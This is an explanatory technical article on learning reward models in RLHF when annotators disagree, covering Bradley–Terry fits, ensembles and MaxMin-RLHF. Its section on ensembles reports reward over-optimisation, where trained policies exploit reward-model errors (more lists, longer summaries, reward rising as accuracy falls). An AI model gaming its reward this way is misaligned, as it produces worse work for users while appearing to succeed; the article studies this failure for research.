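# Learning several reward models from people who disagree: ensembles, multi-objective rewards and distributions over rewards in RLHF

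## How RLHF turns disagreement into a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, instead of on a goal that an engineer has written as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 and which infers a goal from comparisons between behaviours. RLHF is best known for its use in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

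The people who compare answers often disagree. The usual method fits a single scoring function, the reward model, to everyone's judgements, so each answer gets one number even when people are divided over it. To keep more information, researchers have proposed using several reward models, separate scores for different qualities, or a distribution over scores. The case for these alternatives depends on what a single score does to disagreement, and much of that can be worked out with simple algebra.

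### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to a prompt, and each pair in a ranking counted as one comparison. OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, to predict those comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher.

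Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. It assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of

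−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all comparisons, where y_w is the response that the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. Only gaps matter: adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The formula also has no place for the identity of the person who chose. As late as September 2026 Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, counted reward models with this loss among the dominant designs.

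The language model in training is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses, which the field calls a policy. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π_ref:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and a larger coefficient β holds the policy closer to its start. If the policy could take any form at all, the best one would be

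π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) scaling the probabilities so that they sum to one. The proof is short. For a fixed prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

A reward gap of d between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response over the other by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies those odds by about 20. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor flaws in the reward model can grow large at this step. Their β is the inverse of the one used here.

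### How often annotators agree

Two labellers choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, ranging from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. For the later InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not.

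In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report a lower figure, about 63%, for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were a poor sample. Wang and colleagues quote the figure as agreement between annotators in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless assistants, but it does not show how far the crowdworkers differed from one another.

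Most preference data cannot show whether people disagree about a particular pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used two datasets in which several people judged every pair. They set aside pairs on which all annotators reported ties or only slight preferences. Annotators still picked opposite winners in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

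### Noise, criteria and values

Very different populations can have the same agreement rate. Suppose everyone has the same taste, and each person picks the better response with probability 0.84. Two people then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 84% of people favour one response and 16% favour the other. Two people again agree on 73% of pairs.

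Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish random noise from real disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgements after three days. They chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is very small, and the task of judging how a model uses what it remembers about a user is unusual. Still, if people elsewhere are only slightly more consistent, noise could account for much of the disagreement between them.

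Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some recorded choices have no preference behind them. They draw on opinion research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some political issues people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Nor does such noise simply average out. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. (Some of those annotators may also have had a distinct outlook, so the flips need not all be the work of noise.)

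Annotators can also disagree because they are consistently answering different questions. Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. One annotator may take a helpful answer to be an informative one and another an emotionally supportive one, and as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repeating the question will not expose the difference. Asking about each criterion separately may expose it. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was apparently about how to combine helpfulness and safety.

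The remaining disagreement would persist even with clearer instructions. Zhang and colleagues read samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length and level of detail, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22% respectively, and errors that annotators had missed or weighed differently to 14% and 24%. In the MultiPref sample, safety refusals contributed to 16% and the choice between two styles of refusal to 20%. A preference for short answers is real, though hardly a moral value, and more labels will not remove it. More labels do reduce noise, however. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

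### The pooled fit is a Borda count

The reward model's training data contains the conflicting labels but none of these causes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influenced the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They showed that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to the other candidates, and is named after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues find the identity behind this result in earlier work by Ernst Zermelo.

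The proof needs an idealised setting. Fix a prompt with n candidate responses, let annotators compare every pair equally often and without limit, and let each response have its own free score. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. Differentiating the loss with respect to r(y) and setting the result to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z),

where both sums run over all z other than y. The right-hand side is n − 1 times the Borda score of y. Now add ½, which equals σ(r(y) − r(y)), to both sides. The left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) now runs over all n responses and is the same function for every y. Since f rises with t, a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The argument assumes that the best scores are finite. Some unanimous patterns of preference send them to infinity, and Siththaranjan and colleagues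 prevent this with a small penalty on large scores.

To illustrate the consequences, suppose 60% of people value responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively, and the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. When comparing two responses, everyone always chooses the one they value more.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
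| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, but the pooled reward ranks B highest. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy produces B 51% of the time and A 38% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it produces B more than 95% of the time.

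There is a case for choosing B, since everyone ranks it first or second and its average value is 0.7, against 0.6 for A. But the averages match the Borda scores only because the values are evenly spaced. If the larger group valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.5, every comparison would come out the same and B would still win, even though its average value would fall to 0.46, below A's. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much, so a policy that relies on them can lose welfare.

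The outcome also depends on which responses are in the data. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. Adding near-copies of a response can also change which one scores highest, a weakness of Borda's rule that Halpern and colleagues discuss. With C included and four interchangeable versions of A, each version scores 0.54 and B scores 0.52.

Preprocessing matters as much. Many developers replace the individual labels on a pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This discards the soft label, the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, and changes the voting rule. Responses now rank by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A now ranks first even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed.

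### What one score cannot represent

The fitted percentages in the example are wrong because no set of scores could make them right. Under a Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add up along a chain: those of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. A population made up of several groups breaks this rule even if each group obeys it. The pooled share is then a weighted average,

P(y ≻ z) = Σ w_k · σ(r_k(y) − r_k(z)),

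where w_k is the size of group k, and averages of logistic curves do not in general fit a single logistic curve. Suppose the two groups choose with Bradley–Terry noise, at rewards four times the values given above. Then 54% of choices favour A over B and 88% favour B over C. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would predict 90% for A over C. The true share is 64%. Nash learning, which trains a policy on the preference shares directly, avoids this particular constraint by doing without the score.

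Even when the gap between two scores correctly reflects the share of people who prefer each response, it doesn't show how strongly they feel. A gap of zero can mean that everybody is indifferent or that half the population strongly prefers one response and half the other. In practice, reward models often don't produce a narrow gap when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, using scores aggregated over annotators. It separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 points where they were divided, and 0.86 points where most had called a tie. Bradley–Terry models also clearly favored one response in divided pairs, even when the training data included every individual label.

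Real reward models also depart from the Borda result because they score all responses with one shared set of parameters, rather than giving each response an independent score. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and co-workers about rewards that are linear in fixed features of a response. For a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, there is some population in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the learned reward ranks them the other way round. This could not happen with independent scores, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. With shared parameters, a model that fits most of the comparisons well can still get the unanimous one wrong. Later work extends this result to richer classes of reward model. The theorem relies on constructed cases and does not establish how often the reversal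 occurs in trained systems.

### Three meanings of "several reward models"

The obvious response to these limits is to learn more than one reward, but projects that use several reward models have quite different aims.

Some developers train a handful of reward models on the same pooled labels, each from a different random start, and treat the spread of their scores as a warning. These models all estimate the same reward, so their spread reflects model uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data grow. With unlimited comparisons from the three-response population, and with each response free to take any score, every model would arrive at the gaps in the table. They would all rank B first, even though 60% of the people preferred A.

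Other methods aim to recover different people's rewards. For example, one model might score A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, while another scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The difference between these models is population disagreement, which collecting more data does not remove. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction for their method, which predicts a range of scores for each response. That range need not narrow to a point even with infinite data. Recovering separate people's rewards usually requires more information than anonymous choices provide, for instance an annotator identifier that shows which judgements came from the same person.

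A third group of methods learns a separate reward for each quality of a response, such as helpfulness or safety. Two people can agree on how helpful and how safe each response is and still prefer different ones, because one gives more weight to safety. A developer who has learned the separate rewards must therefore still decide whose weights to use.

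## Ensembles trained on the same labels

The simplest way to get several reward models is to train one repeatedly on the same pool of comparisons. The runs differ only in their random seed, the random sample they draw from the pool, or the pretrained language model they start from. Together the models form an ensemble, which developers use to protect the policy from the errors of any single model.

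### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, and its scores are most reliable for responses like those. Training the policy then moves it towards whatever scores highest, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

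Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons, "proxy" reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then judged the policies that the proxies had produced. Gold reward rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

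R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. The derivative is a − b − b log d, so gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A developer who sees only the proxy's score can't tell when training has passed the peak.

### Combining the scores

If the members make different mistakes, combining their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for k members r₁, …, r_k:

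- mean: r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ r_i(x, y)
- minimum: min_i r_i(x, y)
- mean minus variance: r̄(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i(x, y) − r̄(x, y))²

Suppose five ensemble members score one response at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another at 1.8. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.8, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which lowers the first response's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.8.

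Taking the minimum score across an ensemble requires the members' scores to be at comparable levels. Training doesn't ensure this, because the loss depends only on the differences between a model's scores, so members can settle at different levels. If one member's scores were all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum would always be that member's score, and the ensemble would act as a single model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² during training, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

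### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts, with different seeds for the order of the data and the initial values of the final scoring layer. They didn't give members separate subsets of the data, because models trained on less data are less accurate. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. Random flips imitate only the noise in that disagreement, not differences in preference, because the labels still come from a single gold model.

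The first test used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% more when they were noisy (the abstract says up to 70%). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably hurt its performance.

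Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

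Models with different pretraining seeds also made better ensembles. In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n responses chosen by the largest single models beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time on average. Five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of their errors. Taking the plain mean of the models' scores usually did as well as any other rule for combining them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) later combined models of separate principles with similar formulas, and the differences between rules were again within the noise.

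### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not stop reward hacking. In the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and when the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce outputs very different from the preference data, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

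Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into algebra. Suppose each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

and the expected spread of their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. With independent errors, five members cut the variance to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 they cut it only to 0.6σ², and no number of members could bring it below 0.5σ². As ρ approaches 1, averaging stops helping and the spread disappears, so perfect agreement is compatible with a large error. The scores alone can't reveal it. Take any shared error, count it as part of the response's true quality, and subtract it from every member's error: all the scores stay exactly the same. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as fresh human judgements or a checkable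 answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favourable result about averaging reward models from different training runs. If a proxy is close enough to the gold reward, the gains from training on it carry over to the gold reward, and the proof gives the rate at which an ensemble's average converges. But the ensemble converges to the reward that training runs give on average, so adding runs helps only to the extent that this reward is accurate.

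Recent experiments also show a limited benefit. Afrin and Shihab had five scoring models choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the models did individually, and neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance reliably beat the plain average. The test was weak because the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the one being trained. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising.

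### Cheaper constructions

Training and running five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so most later designs share parts between members. One design uses a single network with several heads. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector z, and each head computes its own score from z, for example as w_k · z. Training minimises the average of the heads' Bradley–Terry losses. Because all the heads learn from the same vectors and labels, they tend towards the same solution. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in rewards, therefore adds a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one network led to about as much gold reward as three full models, after one pass through the data instead of three.

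Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow the members to differ throughout the network. Each pretrained weight matrix W stays fixed, and member k adds a small correction B_k A_k to it, where B_k and A_k are narrow matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Each member also has its own scoring head. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues found that random starting values alone gave poor estimates of uncertainty, probably because the members were too similar. They placed the members' corrections side by side in one large matrix and trained the ensemble to favor a high nuclear norm, the sum of that matrix's singular values, which encourages corrections that point in different directions.

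WARM (weight-averaged reward models) merges the ensemble's members into one model. Several reward models start from the same pretrained network and train under different conditions. WARM then averages their parameters, θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M, and trains the policy against the resulting model. If the members' parameters are close together, the merged model's score is approximately the mean of theirs, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), averaging makes scores more reliable on unfamiliar responses. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, without the spread of the members' scores. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks doesn't produce a sensible model, so WARM can't easily use the different pretraining seeds that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

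*RewardUQ* compared four constructions, including heads and adapters, and found that none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of construction. For instance, heads on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained to score responses.

### A divided population with no spread

All these designs estimate the pooled reward, which in the three-response example ranks B first although 60% of people prefer A. If the model can give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry loss has one minimum, up to an added constant. Ensemble members trained on the same data with different seeds therefore reach identical scores, even on a small dataset. Members trained on different random samples of the data approach the same scores as the samples grow. When the scores are identical, their spread is zero, so the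 mean, the minimum and the mean minus variance all equal the pooled reward.

With limited data, some spread remains among the members, and its size depends on the votes. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first of two responses, and each member learns from its own random sample of N votes on that pair. The members' estimates of p then have a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100 votes each, that is 4.9 percentage points if people split 60 to 40, and 2.2 points if they split 95 to 5. The spread is larger for the divided pair when measured this way, but smaller when measured by the gap between the two responses' rewards. The standard deviation of that gap is about 1/√(N p(1 − p)), which gives 0.20 for the divided pair and 0.46 for the nearly unanimous one. Neither measure separates real disagreement from noise, and with 10,000 votes all four figures shrink to a tenth.

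*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they still gave the same responses different scores. But an ensemble will reproduce the division of opinion among annotators only if something makes its models disagree in proportion to the votes, such as the training objective of pairwise-calibrated ensembles.

### Spread as a warning of contested prompts

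Ensemble spread might still be useful for flagging contested prompts. Contested labels are harder to fit, so members might differ more on those prompts, at least in datasets of realistic size. Coste and colleagues provide some support for this, since the variance between their members started much higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, they compared whole datasets, not individual prompts, and the wrong labels were random.

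No published study seems to have compared a reward ensemble's spread with annotator disagreement on individual pairs of responses. The closest measurements compare spread with the ensemble's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of five models' predictions on 37,614 pairs, using an artificial judge to define the right answer. The variance averaged 0.0100 where the ensemble contradicted the judge and 0.0057 where it agreed. Because there was only one artificial judge, the data contained no human disagreement to detect. Even the link between spread and error isn't dependable, because Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its mistakes.

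Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found that text classifiers trained on majority votes were less confident about examples on which annotators had disagreed, in all three datasets it tested. For images, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement, and using several models improved the results modestly. Reward models may do worse. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by narrowing the gap between two scores. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to narrow it.

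The uncertainty that all members share may be a better warning sign. *AERO* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to send to annotators, calculates the entropy of each member's predicted preference, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. The average over members indicates how ambiguous the pair is. Subtracting that average from the entropy of the members' mean prediction leaves the uncertainty due to differences between members.

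In the three-response example, every member predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. The average entropy is 0.98 bits and the difference between members is zero, so only the average reveals disagreement among people. A single well-trained model would give the same 0.98 bits. But errors in the pooled scores make the average misleading for the other two pairs. It is 0.77 bits for A against C, on which people split 60 to 40, and 0.67 bits for B against C, on which they are unanimous.

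Splitting the data by annotator instead of at random would let the ensemble's members learn different tastes. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) did this for text classification. An ensemble of separate models, each trained on one annotator's labels, predicted the majority label worse than a single pooled model, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 53.5 against 57.3, presumably because each member had so few training examples. A shared network with a separate head for each annotator scored 59.5. On posts labelled for hate speech, models of individual annotators also gave uncertainty estimates that matched human disagreement more closely than those of the other methods. The heads are much like those of an ordinary ensemble, but training them requires an annotator identifier on every label.

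## MaxMin-RLHF: a reward model for each group of annotators

A separate model for each annotator has very few labels to learn from. Grouping annotators with similar preferences gives each model more data, and a handful of models can still represent a divided population. But developers don't know the groups in advance, so they have to infer which annotators belong together while learning what each group prefers.

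### Earlier mixtures of rewards

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before language-model researchers did. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had a robot put a banana on one of three shelves, and its users disagreed about which shelf was right. The researchers assumed that the users' answers came from M reward functions in unknown proportions, with no record of who gave which answer.

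Zhao and co-workers had shown theoretically that pairwise comparisons cannot always separate such functions, so Myers and colleagues asked people to rank K options at a time. With unlimited rankings, almost any mixture of M reward functions can provably be recovered if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. Rankings of six options are therefore enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six. Even then, each reward is known only up to an added constant.

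*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used a single reward model that took each person's written opinion as an input. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their views on political questions, and a language model drafted 16 candidate consensus statements. The reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions.

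One of Bakker and colleagues' welfare functions was the max-min rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which picks the statement that the least satisfied person likes best. To apply it, they assumed that preferences were "cardinal and comparable between participants". They tested several welfare functions on people and found no reliable difference between them in average or minimum agreement.

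### Sorting the annotators

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to groups whose rewards they learned from comparisons. Their method needs an annotator identifier on every label and a number of groups fixed in advance. It starts with one reward model r_u for each group u and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose model makes that person's choices most probable. This is the u with the largest product of σ(r_u(x, y_w) − r_u(x, y_l)) over all the person's comparisons.
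2. Refit each r_u with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, on the labels of the annotators now assigned to it.

The procedure is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit mixture models. It assigns each annotator entirely to the most likely group, whereas the textbook version divides each annotator among the groups in proportion to their probabilities. Like other such procedures, it can settle on a poor grouping if the starting models are poor.

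The identifier matters because it links a person's choices, so weak evidence from each one can be combined. If one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, a single choice favours the first model by 1.4 to 1, and ten choices favour it by 29 to 1.

### Training for the worst-off group

Once it has the group rewards, MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that solves

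max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and makes a reinforcement learning update on that group's reward. As that group catches up, another becomes the worst off and the updates switch to its reward. *MPO* (2025) criticises the method as unstable, because the objectives compete, and as computationally intensive. It proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less computation.

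In the three-response example without the KL penalty, a policy that produces B with probability b and A otherwise gives the larger group an average value of 1 − b/2 and the smaller group b. These are equal at b = 2/3, so MaxMin produces B two thirds of the time and A the rest, and each group gets 2/3. Producing C would not help, since both groups value B more than C.

The pooled reward would lead to B every time, which gives the larger group 0.5 and the smaller group 1. MaxMin raises the minimum from 0.5 to 0.67, while the average over everyone falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67. MaxMin would choose the same mixture if the groups were split 99 to 1, because its objective doesn't include their sizes.

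### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It concerns the alignment gap of a group u: how far the single-reward policy falls short of the group's best policy, when both are judged by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. Their theorem states that

gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L) · ε(1 − η(u)) / D².

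The quantities have these meanings:

- η(u) is group u's share of the population that gives the feedback, so the bound is higher for smaller groups.
- ε measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between u's choice probabilities and those of a reference group, minus the largest distance between any other group and that reference group. With only two groups, it is simply the distance between them.
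- D and λ describe the features from which the reward is computed, since the theorem assumes that rewards are linear. D is the maximum length of a feature vector, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant.
- L is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.
- β is the coefficient of the KL penalty.

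The proof supports only a weaker bound. It squares the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's, but then substitutes a lower limit for that distance without squaring it. The numerator should contain ε²(1 − η(u))². For a group with a 20% share and ε = 0.5, this term is 0.16 instead of 0.4.

The proof of the optimal-policy formula also shows that any policy π falls short of the group's best policy π_u* by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_u*), averaged over prompts. The gap is therefore zero only if the two policies are the same.

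If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a zero gap for both. In the example, even MaxMin's policy leaves each group a third of a point short of its best. The impossibility comes from having one policy for everyone, so it remains when the developer learns several rewards. Learning several rewards does let the developer decide how to divide the shortfall between the groups, whereas under a pooled reward the division depends on how many labels each group supplied.

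### The experiments

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The labels came from two artificial groups, with 80% favouring positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and 20% favouring short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the same review could satisfy both groups.

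The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 acted as the annotators and was instructed to give the two groups in each pair opposite preferences. In one pair, one group preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other pairs contrasted concise with informative responses and friendly with unfriendly ones. Each pair had 60 training users, 30 from each group, and the method learned two reward models. After four rounds, it had assigned every user to the correct group, though the equal group sizes and opposite instructions made this about as easy as it could be.

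The researchers also trained single reward models on uneven mixtures of the first pair of groups. Accuracy on the minority's comparisons fell from 0.704 with equal groups to 0.488 at a ratio of 2:1 and 0.42 at 10:1, while accuracy on the majority's comparisons rose from 0.668 to 0.716 at 10:1. Random guessing would score 0.5, so at 10:1 the model's predictions for the minority systematically followed the majority's preferences.

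The final test compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged the answers by each group's preferences, giving the following win rates in percent. In the 10:1 row, the expert, informative and unfriendly groups are the minorities.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
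| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The clustering was demonstrated only on evenly split users, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six columns, but by only 0.8 to 8 points, and a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. It leads the 10:1 policies by more among the minorities, 10 to 15 points, but those policies learned from far fewer minority labels.

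*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF also fall as its share of the annotators shrinks. The MaxMin-RLHF objective gives small and large groups the same weight, but a small group's reward model has fewer labels to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore learns a representation that all groups share, so that the minority's model can benefit from the majority's data. It reduces to MaxMin-RLHF when the groups have nothing in common.

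### Comparing one group's reward with another's

MaxMin-RLHF has to compare rewards across groups to find the worst-off group, but choices between responses don't provide a common scale. Suppose we add 1 to all the smaller group's values in the example, so that it values A, B and C at 1, 2 and 1.5. The gaps between its values stay the same, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry probabilities do too. Even unlimited comparisons therefore could not distinguish the new values from the old.

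The MaxMin policy, however, changes completely. The smaller group now gets at least 1 from any response, and the larger group can reach 1 only if the policy always produces A, so the policy produces A every time. If the arbitrary constant instead lowers the smaller group's original values by 0.5, the policy produces B every time.

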